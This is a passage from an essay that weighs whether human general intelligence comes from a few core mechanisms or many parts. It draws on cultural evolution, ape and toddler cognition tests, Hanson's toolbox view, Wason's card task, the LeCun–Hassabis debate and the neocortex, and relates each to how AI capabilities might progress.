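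If the two claims are independent, Ngo's estimates give Christiano's reply a 15 per cent chance of being entirely right. When a reader pressed him, Ngo said he had changed his mind only a little, because each further layer of argument made him less sure that he was asking the right question. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had misread the reply. He compared evolution to a physics student who picks up abstract algebra very quickly late in the course. The student's algebra improves suddenly, but the earlier lack of it was not an oversight, because the student was trying to learn physics. By this reasoning, Shah expects steady progress even from AI researchers who search no more cleverly than evolution, as long as they judge their systems by usefulness.

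Christiano's reply requires researchers to measure the right thing, though Shah is right that it does not require them to be clever. If they score systems on something else, Ngo's comparison with evolution applies again. Ngo proposed a thought experiment that separates the two positions, in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would advance much more smoothly than human ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the human one, because some abilities may be of little use until others are in place.

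## Lost explorers and toddlers: the part played by culture

An engineer who designs a ship starts from what thousands of other people have already found out. The human lead over chimpanzees may therefore lie partly outside the individual brain, in cumulative culture, the know-how that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that the gradual accumulation of local technologies was crucial to the spread of humans across the globe. If they are right, the small change that separated humans from chimpanzees may have made humans better at learning from others and, only through that, better at everything else.

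### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich often illustrates the part played by culture with lost explorers, capable adults who had to live off unfamiliar land without the local people's know-how. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, by Henrich and McElreath, opens with the best-known case. In December 1860 Robert Burke, William Wills and two companions left their base camp at Cooper Creek, in central Australia, for the northern coast. They had camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. They reached the tidal swamps near the coast after eight weeks, ran short of food on the way back and began eating their pack animals. One man died. When Burke, Wills and John King got back to the camp in April 1861, their support party had just left, leaving them limited supplies. The three set out for the nearest outpost, 240 kilometres away, but never reached it.

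The Yandruwandha people lived well along the same creek, catching fish and making bread from the spore cases of a fern called nardoo. They shared both with the explorers until Burke quarrelled with them and drove them off by firing his pistol, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* The three men then gathered nardoo for themselves. They ate their fill but grew steadily weaker. Friends of the ANBG's *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* quotes Wills's diary, which describes starvation on nardoo as "by no means unpleasant, but for the weakness one feels". He and Burke died around the end of June. King went looking for the Yandruwandha, who treated him as one of their own until a rescue party arrived in September, according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*.

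Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1, and a long shortage of B1 causes beriberi. In a chapter of the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), Philip Clarke describes how Aboriginal cooks pounded the spore cases, rinsed them and baked the meal into cakes. One nineteenth-century observer watched people feed the cases between two stones a few grains at a time, crush them with a single blow, knead the flour with water and bake the dough in ashes. Aboriginal people generally gathered the cases from dry mud, and the enzyme is most active in green, growing plants.

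Henrich and McElreath conclude that no inborn module and no general skill at weighing costs and benefits could have given these men a way to detoxify nardoo or make a fishing net. Foragers learn such methods from other people, often without knowing why they work. The BBC's account gives cassava as a parallel. South American growers scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, leave the solids for two days and then bake them, and they say only that this is their custom. A shorter process removes the bitter taste and the immediate danger of cyanide, but the food can still slowly poison people who live on it, until their legs are suddenly paralysed. Even a clever cook who judged each step by taste would drop steps that prevent this poisoning.

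The story of Burke and Wills doesn't fit this lesson neatly. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* says the explorers ate nardoo raw, while the BBC says they made it into cakes. The Friends of the ANBG write only that they "probably" died of beriberi, and add that the Yandruwandha had a varied diet that supplied the missing vitamins. Two other members of the expedition, Lyons and McPherson, got lost further south and survived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, had brought them to local people before going back for help. Burke and Wills may have died as much from eating almost nothing but nardoo as from skipping a step in preparing it.

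That hardly weakens Henrich's case, since the explorers' inability to catch the fish left them with almost nothing else to eat. But the story compares people who have know-how with people who lack it, while the argument from evolution compares people with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee would not have survived long at Cooper Creek either. Human minds worked out how to prepare nardoo, over however many generations, and Burke's fate does not show how good those minds had to be.

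### How know-how may have enlarged the brain

Henrich's answer to this, in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is that know-how and the brain drove each other's growth.

1. A group of early humans has a few skills worth learning, such as digging up roots or using fire.
2. People who learn well from others pick up more of these skills and raise more children.
3. Over many generations, the group evolves larger brains, longer childhoods and a stronger tendency to watch and copy skilled people.
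4. Better learners lose fewer skills and add more improvements, so the stock of know-how grows.
5. A larger stock makes good learning more valuable still, and the process returns to step 2.

This loop cannot start merely because copying saves effort. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this with a simple model, which Henrich and McElreath explain. If the right behaviour yields 10 units of food and working it out alone uses up 3, an individual learner ends up with 7. While copiers are rare, most of the people they copy have worked things out recently, and a copier who is right nine times in ten averages 9. But as copiers multiply, they increasingly copy one another, and when the environment changes they pass on behaviour that no longer works. Copying keeps spreading until copiers are right only seven times in ten, at which point everybody averages 7, the same as if nobody copied.

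Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found two solutions to this problem. In the first, learners copy only when working things out for themselves is hard, which brings a modest gain. In the second, copying lets skills accumulate beyond what anyone could discover in a lifetime, which Henrich and McElreath think matters far more. This happens only if learners copy the technique itself. A young ape that spends time near a nut-cracking site may learn to crack nuts sooner, but it still has to discover how for itself, and its offspring will start from the same place. If it copies the details of the technique, it can start from what the previous generation had learned.

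The loop is also hard to start. Large brains use a lot of energy and are useful enough to justify it only if there is plenty to learn, but know-how accumulates only among animals with brains good enough to learn it. Henrich suggests that living on the ground got human ancestors past this point. It freed their hands, left discarded tools where others could find them, and exposed them to predators, which pushed them into larger groups with more individuals to copy. He admits that this part is speculative. A theory of human culture has to explain why such a useful mechanism is so rare, and this account at least does that.

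### The same tests for apes and toddlers

If Henrich is right, humans should differ from apes most in how they learn from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known test of this, reported in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each subject spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

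The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. A subject might have to track a hidden reward as cups changed places, or choose the larger of two amounts. The social tasks required subjects to follow another's gaze, use gestures to find food, or solve a problem after watching someone else do it. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin in both kinds of task.

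| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (others' goals and attention) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

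Herrmann and colleagues take this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special social skills for absorbing their group's knowledge and built the rest of their abilities on those skills. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, go further. They expect that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much as an ape does, because the child's gift for absorbing culture would be useless without a culture to learn from.

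The two averages depend heavily on a few trials. One of the four causality tasks was a single attempt to pull in a reward with a stick, and 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of the toddlers. On the other three, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. The social-learning score comes from three trials. Without those trials and the stick task, the children lead by about 5 points in the physical tasks and 20 in the social ones. These figures are no better than the published ones, because the tasks to drop were chosen after seeing the results. But they suggest that the children were ahead in both areas, and much further ahead in the social tasks.

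Herrmann and colleagues also noticed the causality scores. They allow that the distinctive human ability may be understanding unseen causes, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That would be a single ability with very wide uses, which would support the few-mechanisms view.

Critics have asked whether the apes did badly because the testers were human. Tomasello and Moll reply that earlier studies with many of these tasks found no difference between human and ape partners, and that the children were the shyest of the three groups. This reasonably answers the concern about the testers, but it doesn't address upbringing. In 2011 Jamie Russell, William Hopkins and colleagues gave similar tests to apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories and to a few apes raised in constant communication with people. The second group did better, especially at communication, and scored close to the German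 children. Differences in experience therefore probably explain some of the gap found in 2007.

Age is another problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. Older children easily beat apes at physical tasks, but this could be due to culture or just to a maturing brain. The tests also measured what subjects could do within a few trials, not how fast they improved over many. In the oddity task described earlier, whose only social element is that a person hands out the food, children aged three to five needed about a tenth as many trials as chimpanzees.

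In the most awkward follow-up, Vanessa Schmitt, Julia Fischer and colleagues gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons in 2012. The monkeys scored about as well as the great apes on most of it, despite their much smaller brains. If macaques and chimpanzees score so similarly, the battery may be too coarse to detect a difference in general intelligence. In that case, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weak evidence of equal ability. The toddlers' lead in social learning, however, is too big to explain away like this.

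### Copying with loss: the Tasmanian model

How much know-how survives may depend on the number of learners as well as their ability. In a model that Henrich published in 2004, each of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. But the attempts vary, with a spread β, and now and then someone does better than the original through luck or insight. The more people try, the likelier this becomes. In each generation, average skill changes by

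Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill stays level when the loss and the gain cancel out, which happens at a population of e^(α/β − 0.577). If the typical loss is eight times the spread, about 1,670 people can maintain the skill. If it is nine times the spread, the skill needs about 4,550. Complicated skills, which are harder to copy, disappear first from a small population.

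Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, roughly 4,000 people lived there, with one of the simplest tool kits ever recorded. They made no bone tools and ate no scaled fish, though archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older layers on the island. Henrich attributes the loss to a population too small to keep up its hardest skills.

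Many archaeologists disagree. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the tools suited the island's environment and how its people moved around it, so there was no failure that needed explaining. People may also have given up fish because seals and shellfish were better food for the effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues, several of them archaeologists, reviewed the wider evidence and found little support for a link between population size and complex technology. They also objected that the models rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that everybody can find and copy the most skilled person.

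Comparative studies disagree about how well population size predicts the variety of a group's tools. Michelle Kline and Boyd found in 2010 that larger populations on ten Pacific islands or island groups had more kinds of fishing gear. Mark Collard and colleagues found that, among hunter-gatherers, the riskiness of the environment predicted the variety of tools better than population did. Even if Tasmania turns out to be a poor example, at least one clear case shows that skills can vanish when too few people have them. An epidemic among the Inuit of north-west Greenland in the 1820s killed many of the older people. The survivors still needed kayaks, but they went without kayaks and bows for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island showed them how to make them again.

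### Puzzle boxes for chimpanzees and bumblebees

Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented alone. Two experiments in 2024 cast doubt on this. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary, 66 animals in all, a box that released peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them worked out how to do this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and over the next two months 14 others learned to use the box.

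Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. Their box held sugar water that a bee could reach only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then a red one, with no reward for the first push. Bees without a demonstrator failed to open it even after 24 days. To train the demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward for pushing the blue tab. Of 15 bees that then watched a demonstrator, five learned to open the box without receiving that extra reward.

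In both experiments, people designed the solution and taught it to the demonstrators, and neither the bees nor the chimpanzees went on to improve it. Three months, or 24 days, is also a short time in which to conclude that a species could never invent something. But if a bee, with a brain of about a million neurons, can copy a sequence it would not have found by itself, then the ability to copy what one could not invent does not set humans apart.

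Later in 2024, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed a different dividing line between human and animal culture. They think many animal traditions are cumulative but each runs into a limit, while human culture is open-ended and can keep producing new kinds of things. They attribute this to the human ability to plan and pass on long sequences of actions with goals nested inside larger goals. Their explanation is close to the proposals about memory for sequences and information capacity in the previous section, which came from people who were not mainly studying culture. It also moves the critical change partly back into the individual brain.

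### A threshold in copying

Henrich's equation shows how a tiny change in that brain could have had huge effects. In a population of 1,000 with a spread of 1, the gain in each generation is about 7.5. If copying loses 7.6, skills decay. If it loses 7.4, they grow, and they grow in every generation after that. An improvement of less than three per cent in how well people copy makes the difference between a species that keeps losing its inventions and one that builds on them. (The equation leaves out whatever slows growth as skills become harder, so it describes the start of the process better than its later course.)

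Step 4 of the argument from evolution, that a small set of changes produced very broad ability, still holds on this account, but step 5 changes. If the only addition was a better ability to copy others, the answer is still "a few mechanisms", but they explain how people acquire so much knowledge. An engineer who built only that ability would have a system that learns very well but has nothing to learn from. AI developers can supply that material, because language models learn from human text.

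In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses culture to argue against expecting a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical burst in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general. An animal learns all its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the genes of the next generation remains. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a generation of 20 years. If culture saves only one in 10,000 of these updates, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Human ability could therefore take off without any sudden improvement in human brains, as soon as people began to pass on a useful amount of what they learned.

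Pope sees no comparable waste in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning inside a model, deleting the result and then making one small adjustment to the design. So he thinks there is no hidden store of learning for an AI to unlock, and that the human jump is no reason to expect a similar one in AI. He still thinks fast progress is possible if AI systems speed up AI research or collect their own training data, but he wants people to judge those possibilities on evidence from AI.

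The figure of 100,000 assumes that one update in a brain is worth one generation of natural selection, and nobody knows how to compare the two. The archaeological record is a harder test. Early humans made stone hand axes to much the same pattern for over a million years, and probably learned how from one another. If so, passing on some knowledge was not enough to set off rapid progress, and something else had to improve first. Pope's main point doesn't depend on the 100,000 figure, though. The human jump had a particular cause, and anyone who predicts a similar jump in AI has to say what would cause it there.

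Ngo adds a reason why the human change was so abrupt. In an online conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he observes that early humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, and would have developed more gradually if there had been one. He argues that AI systems arrive in a world full of people, who will do whatever the systems cannot yet do. The philosopher Magnus Vinding takes a similar view in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, where he calls the start of language and cumulative technology a step from zero to one, which later minds can extend but not repeat.

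Yudkowsky replies that the human story looks uniquely complicated only because people know it in detail. They don't yet know the story of AI, so they imagine it will be smooth, but he thinks it will have some odd thresholds too. One candidate he gives is that an AI might run more and more of itself, whereas human brains cannot join together or grow by adding more of the same. Ngo objected at the time that extra computing power was hard to use once a network had finished training. That objection is weaker now, because companies sell models that do better when they work longer on a problem. Even so, Yudkowsky's reply supports only the claim that some jump is possible, because a threshold nobody has identified could be any size.

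A stronger objection to the cultural account is that apes who receive human culture do not acquire it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. She learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases but never said a word, while the boy began to imitate her, barking for his food. Tomasello and Moll describe three young chimpanzees, also raised by humans, who worked with a person to get food out of an apparatus. When the person suddenly stopped, none tried to bring their partner back. In a similar study, all the children, aged 18 and 24 months, tried to do so at least once.

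Pope attributes human breadth to the expanding store of things to learn, not to a small change in the brain's architecture. Gua had access to much of that store but could use very little of it. Russell's results show that a human upbringing helps apes, so experience accounts for part of the difference. But no ape has learned enough from people to teach other apes to read or count. Some difference in the brain has to come before the culture, though it may be as small as a few per cent less lost each time one individual copies another.

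## Metabolism and logic gates: generality from a large set of parts

Robin Hanson has suggested that the human brain, like a bacterium, is general because it has a very large set of parts that work together in many combinations. This is probably the strongest version of the many-parts view, since it also explains the sudden rise of humans, which otherwise looks like the result of one important addition.

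### Spare enzymes in bacteria

A single-celled organism has to make everything it needs from the food around it. It does this with enzymes, proteins that each speed up particular chemical reactions. In *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, Hanson quotes the biologist Andreas Wagner on *E. coli*, a gut bacterium with more than 900 of these reactions. When its only food is glucose, more than 60 per cent of them are idle, and it could lose any one of more than 70 per cent without growing more slowly. But it can also live on over 80 other sources of carbon, and different foods require different reactions.

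Hanson thinks such organisms are general because they have a large library of enzymes, though making those enzymes takes energy. Animals, by contrast, have no spare bones for new uses. Hanson argues that the demands on a skeleton are predictable enough for one good design to meet them. The drawback is that skeletons adapt slowly.

A large library can also produce abilities that natural selection never favoured. In 2013 Aditya Barve and Wagner assembled random metabolisms on a computer, requiring only that each could live on glucose. Most could also live on other foods, on average about five of the 49 tested. This resembles, on a modest scale, how people can do physics with brains that evolved for something else.

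Spare parts also help organisms evolve. Natural selection tends to get stuck when every small change makes an organism worse, even if a much better design exists many changes away. Wagner argues that populations can get around this because many different sets of enzymes give an organism the same abilities. A population can drift from one set to another without losing those abilities, until a useful change is only one step away. Matias Rodrigues and Wagner (2011), in *Genotype networks, innovation, and robustness in sulfur metabolism*, found that equivalent metabolisms form large connected networks of this kind. Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, built three small networks of this kind in living *E. coli*, though with gene regulation rather than metabolism.

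### Circuits of four and sixteen gates

Hanson illustrates the value of spare parts with an example from electronics. A logic gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives one output. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Several gates wired together can turn four inputs into four outputs. There are 16 possible inputs, and a circuit can answer each with any of 16 outputs, so the number of different functions is

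16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Hanson says that four gates are enough to compute any of these functions, but that blind search needs more, and that sixteen are enough for it. He is wrong about the four gates. *The evolvability of programmable hardware* (Raman and Wagner, 2010), the source of his example, reports 467 million possible four-gate circuits. Each circuit computes only one function, so they cannot cover all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions. They compute about 4 million, or one in 4.5 trillion. Adding gates therefore widens the range of functions that circuits can compute and also makes evolution easier. This supports Hanson's case better than his own version of the example does.

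Raman and Wagner concentrated on circuits with sixteen gates, of which there are about 10⁴⁵. They defined a small change as replacing one gate or moving one connection, so two circuits can differ by at most 52 small changes. In a typical circuit, more than half of all small changes made no difference to the function. They then took 1,000 circuits and altered each one at random for 2,000 steps, always preserving its function. On average, the circuits ended up 98 per cent of the maximum distance from where they started, which shows that two circuits can do the same job with almost nothing in common.

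After a circuit had drifted six steps, more than two thirds of the functions one change away were functions that no neighbour of the original circuit computed. Circuits for different functions were also close together. One useful function shifts four digits one place to the right, and another shifts them to the left and moves the first digit to the end. Three changes were enough to turn a circuit for one into a circuit for the other. For pairs of rare functions, the typical shortest distance was about ten changes.

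A short route may still be hard to find. There are nearly 16 billion ways to choose which ten of 52 settings to change, before deciding how to change each one. Raman and Wagner mapped the space of circuits by sampling and random walks, but did not test how long evolution would take to reach a particular function. They also say they don't know whether the results hold for circuits with thousands or millions of gates.

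Hanson himself raised a deeper problem. If spare parts reduce fitness, natural selection should remove them and leave a minimal design, which Raman and Wagner call "utterly unevolvable". Wagner's answer, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his book *Arrival of the Fittest*, is that living things must withstand heat, cold, moisture and dryness, so a part they don't use now may become essential later. Hanson was not sure this was enough, because selection would still remove any part that none of the usual environments required.

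Faults may be another reason to keep spare parts. *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* describes an experiment in which digital circuits evolved with components that sometimes failed. Evolution favoured larger circuits, and these produced better solutions than circuits whose parts always worked. Brains must also cope with dying cells and injuries, so the same pressure could have preserved spare capacity in them.

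### From enzymes to brains

Hanson's account of the brain goes roughly like this.

1. Evolution supplies a large number of mental tools, more than any one task requires, with many connections among them.
2. A young brain tries out combinations of tools. As it finds routes that work, it prunes the long connections it does not need.
3. As a person practises a task, the brain uses fewer tools for it, so a smaller volume of the brain is active.
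4. When injury destroys some tools, the brain can often do the same job with a different combination.
5. At some point, human ancestors had enough tools, or good enough ones, to copy one another reliably. Culture could then search for useful combinations far faster than evolution.

The fifth step explains the sudden rise of humans even if general intelligence has no simple core. The last tools to arrive need not have been special, just as the last ten metres of the bridge were not. This explanation fits the evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and it fits the threshold in Henrich's equation for copying.

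Some evidence supports the middle steps. In 1979 Peter Huttenlocher found that the density of connections in the frontal cortex peaks at age one or two, at about 50 per cent above the adult average. In 1992 Richard Haier and colleagues scanned eight people before and after they practised the computer game Tetris for several weeks. Their scores rose more than sevenfold, while several areas of their brains used less energy. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to speak and attend school, though often with lasting weakness on one side of the body.

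A brain with one general learning procedure could also begin with too many connections, become more efficient with practice and use healthy tissue to relearn what it had lost. Engineers can often delete most of the connections in a trained neural network with little loss of performance, but this doesn't prove that the network began with a large set of tools. The evidence on practice is also inconsistent. In 1995 Avi Karni and colleagues found that weeks of practising a sequence of finger movements enlarged the active area of the motor cortex.

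Hanson estimates that someone with a working computer copy of a brain could, for many jobs, remove 50 to 90 per cent of it before performance fell too far. If he is right, this partly supports the idea that an AI needs only part of what is in a human brain, but the necessary part would differ from job to job.

Besides the tools, Hanson supposes that brains have "some simple general ways to search" for combinations of them. A supporter of the few-mechanisms view could say that this search is the core of intelligence and that the tools are what it works on. Hanson would reply that searching achieves little without many good tools to combine.

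### The modular mind and Wason's four cards

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby also believe that the mind has many specialised parts, but their modules have more definite functions than Hanson's tools. They argue that natural selection gave human ancestors separate programs for recurring problems, such as choosing a mate, avoiding infection and spotting cheaters. Their best-known evidence for a cheater-spotting program comes from a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966.

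In the original version, a person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The person must turn over only the cards that could show the rule is false. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

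| Rule | What the four cards show | Correct choice | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vowel has an even number on the back | E, K, 4, 7 | E and 7 | usually below 10% |
| Anyone drinking beer must be over 19 | beer, cola, 22, 16 | beer and 16 | about 73% |
| A man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo | cassava, nuts, tattoo, no tattoo | cassava and no tattoo | about 75% |

Richard Griggs and James Cox tested the beer rule on students in Florida in 1982, asking them to imagine they were police officers. The students did well, but none of them solved an abstract version. They may have succeeded just because they knew about drinking laws, so in 1989 Cosmides published experiments with rules that were new to everyone. In one story, eating cassava was a privilege reserved for married men, who wore tattoos. Only about a fifth of people solved an equally unfamiliar rule when she presented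 it as a plain description.

Cosmides also reversed the cassava rule to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava. Logically, the cards to check are now the man with a tattoo and the man eating nuts. Most people still chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, because they were looking for somebody who had taken a benefit without being entitled to it. This is her strongest result, because a general improvement in logical reasoning would not produce it.

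Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission and obligation, without a special module for detecting cheating. People also reason well about safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, which involve no exchange of benefits. Cosmides and Tooby attributed this to another module. They could cite R.M., a patient with brain damage who in 2002 solved about 70 per cent of puzzles about safety but only 39 per cent of puzzles about social exchange. One patient is weak evidence, but the difference is hard to explain if both kinds of puzzle depend on exactly the same process.

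The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the comparison was unfair. In the abstract version, people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the beer version they accept the rule and look for someone breaking it, which is simpler. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto showed in 1995 that people also do well with purely factual rules if the story makes a possible exception easy to think of.

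Language models further weaken the case for an inborn module. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that large language models also did better on Wason's puzzle with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Nobody had built a cheater detector into the models, although they may have picked up human habits from their training text. The puzzle shows that people reason much better about some subjects than others, but not whether the difference comes from inherited architecture or from what they have learned by adulthood.

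### Tooby's iron law of intelligence

Tooby (2015) applies this work to AI in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, claiming that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". A program for judging how solid objects move is useful because it ignores almost everything else, and it would misread a facial expression. Tooby therefore thinks there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover, and that adding neurons or transistors will not produce one. Evolution instead bundled many "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own domain, and the bundle has fewer blind spots than any one of them.

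He recognises that a bundle of programs creates new problems. The brain has to determine when each program will help and when it will do harm. Programs that store information differently need a common format before they can share it, and the brain needs a way to decide which program prevails when they conflict. Tooby was once halfway up a cliff in the Sierra when his fear of falling clashed with his need to keep climbing to safety.

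These problems suggest how both sides could be right. If evolution found a good general method of choosing among programs and translating between them, that method would itself be a mechanism with very wide uses. The iron law also applies more clearly to a finished skill than to a procedure for learning skills. A brain trained to read X-rays could have learned to read music instead, though its training did not make it a master algorithm.

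### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, denies that human intelligence is general. On a podcast in December 2025, he said that humans seem general to themselves but are highly specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

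Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he called the brain an approximate version of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and said such a system could in theory learn anything computable. He also thought humans' invention of chess, science and the Boeing 747 was more remarkable than their imperfect play at chess.

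Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines and say it would make little difference if brains were, because people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and fail to notice the rest. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem.

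A small circuit shows why the theorem holds. With four inputs and one output, its table of correct answers has 16 rows. If a learner is given 15 of them, exactly two functions fit, one with 0 in the last row and one with 1. If every function is equally likely, no learner can predict that row better than chance. A learner that favors simple rules will do better than chance only if simple rules are common.

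That makes every successful learner specialised in a sense, but the learner could have any number of parts. Even a single procedure that expects simple rules would be specialised. LeCun doesn't really share Tooby's view, since Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to rely on a few broad methods, namely self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data, and internal models of the world.

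Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weak. A home computer from the 1980s with enough extra memory could run any program, but it could not learn chemistry until somebody wrote a program that learns. His point about aircraft and chess is much better. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to do, and it is hard to see how programming fits that range unless it consists of older, smaller tasks.

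### Why nobody needed a chemistry module

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point against Hanson in 2017 while discussing AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. He argued that humans did not evolve separate modules for physics, chemistry and computer science, but gained these abilities as by-products of others. He therefore expected AI to reach human level in chemistry and mechanical engineering at about the same time. He still thought that general reasoning would probably require many different insights, though perhaps not as many as Hanson believed.

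Another participant replied that nobody believes in a chemistry module. A toolbox contains a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, each of which does a narrow part of many jobs, rather than a single tool for building wardrobes. People might likewise do chemistry with mental tools for imagining shapes, keeping track of quantities, remembering sequences and working out causes, all of which were useful long before chemistry existed.

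Such tools are like Yudkowsky's shared subproblems, and there could be many of them. They would also explain why many abilities could appear at around the same time. Suppose there are 100 tools and each job requires a different random set of ten. With 50 tools, only about one job in 1,700 is possible. With 80, about one in ten is possible, and with 90, about one in three. The last ten tools make the remaining two thirds possible, although none of them is more important than any of the first ten. General intelligence can therefore seem to an outside observer to arrive suddenly, even when the tools accumulate gradually.

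Hanson expects AI to progress fairly steadily as researchers collect more tools, except when they find an unusually powerful one or pass the threshold for an important job. The example suggests less steady progress, though real jobs would share some tools, which would change the numbers.

A few learning procedures could have built the specialised parts found in an adult brain, so finding those parts doesn't show whether intelligence rests on a large toolbox or a small core. A better test is a task that evolution could not have prepared anyone for and that doesn't break down into familiar subtasks. A learner with a general core should slowly build the part it lacks, while one with a fixed toolbox should stay poor at the task however long it practises. Such tasks are hard to identify in people, since almost any subject that humans can teach one another may already suit the tools they have.

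AI allows a more direct test, because engineers know what they put into a system before training. The participant who defended the toolbox said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. If engineers instead had to add a separately designed part for each new field, that would favour the toolbox. A system trained on human writing is a less clear case, because a simple learning procedure may be acquiring tools that people have already made.

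## The neocortex: one learning procedure or many specialised areas

If human intelligence has a general core, the neocortex is the most likely place to find it. People use this outer sheet of the brain to see, plan, speak and control their hands, and damage to it can take away any of these abilities. Some neuroscientists think the whole sheet learns by one procedure, so a single mechanism would explain most of what it does. Others think it performs many different computations, even though it looks much the same throughout.

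### A repeated circuit with about six layers

A human neocortex spread flat would cover about three sheets of A4 paper. It is two to four millimetres thick and is folded to fit inside the skull. Its neurons lie in about six layers, which differ in their cells and connections. In a typical sensory area, the thalamus, a relay near the centre of the brain, passes signals from the eyes, ears or skin mainly to layer 4. Neurons there send signals to layers 2 and 3, which connect with other areas of the cortex and with the layers below. Layers 5 and 6 send signals out of the cortex, some of them back to the thalamus.

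Variants of this circuit recur across the whole sheet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes puts the number of repeating units at 100 million, which works out to about 160 neurons each.

Different areas nevertheless do different jobs. Damage at the back of the cortex can cause blindness, while damage low in the left frontal lobe can make speech slow and broken. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into about 50 areas by how they looked under a microscope. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues combined several kinds of brain scan and identified 180 areas in each hemisphere. The main areas lie in nearly the same places in everyone.

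The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that all these areas perform the same basic operation. On his hypothesis, an area is visual because its input comes from the eyes, and another controls movement because its output goes to the muscles. People who hold this view today usually mean that the areas share a learning procedure. By adulthood, an area that has learned to recognise faces holds very different content from one that has learned to plan a journey.

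If Mountcastle was right, evolution could have enlarged the human cortex by making more of the same units, which fits the evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. People could also learn to read without having evolved a reading circuit, and anyone who discovered how one small piece of cortex learns would understand much of how the rest learns.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

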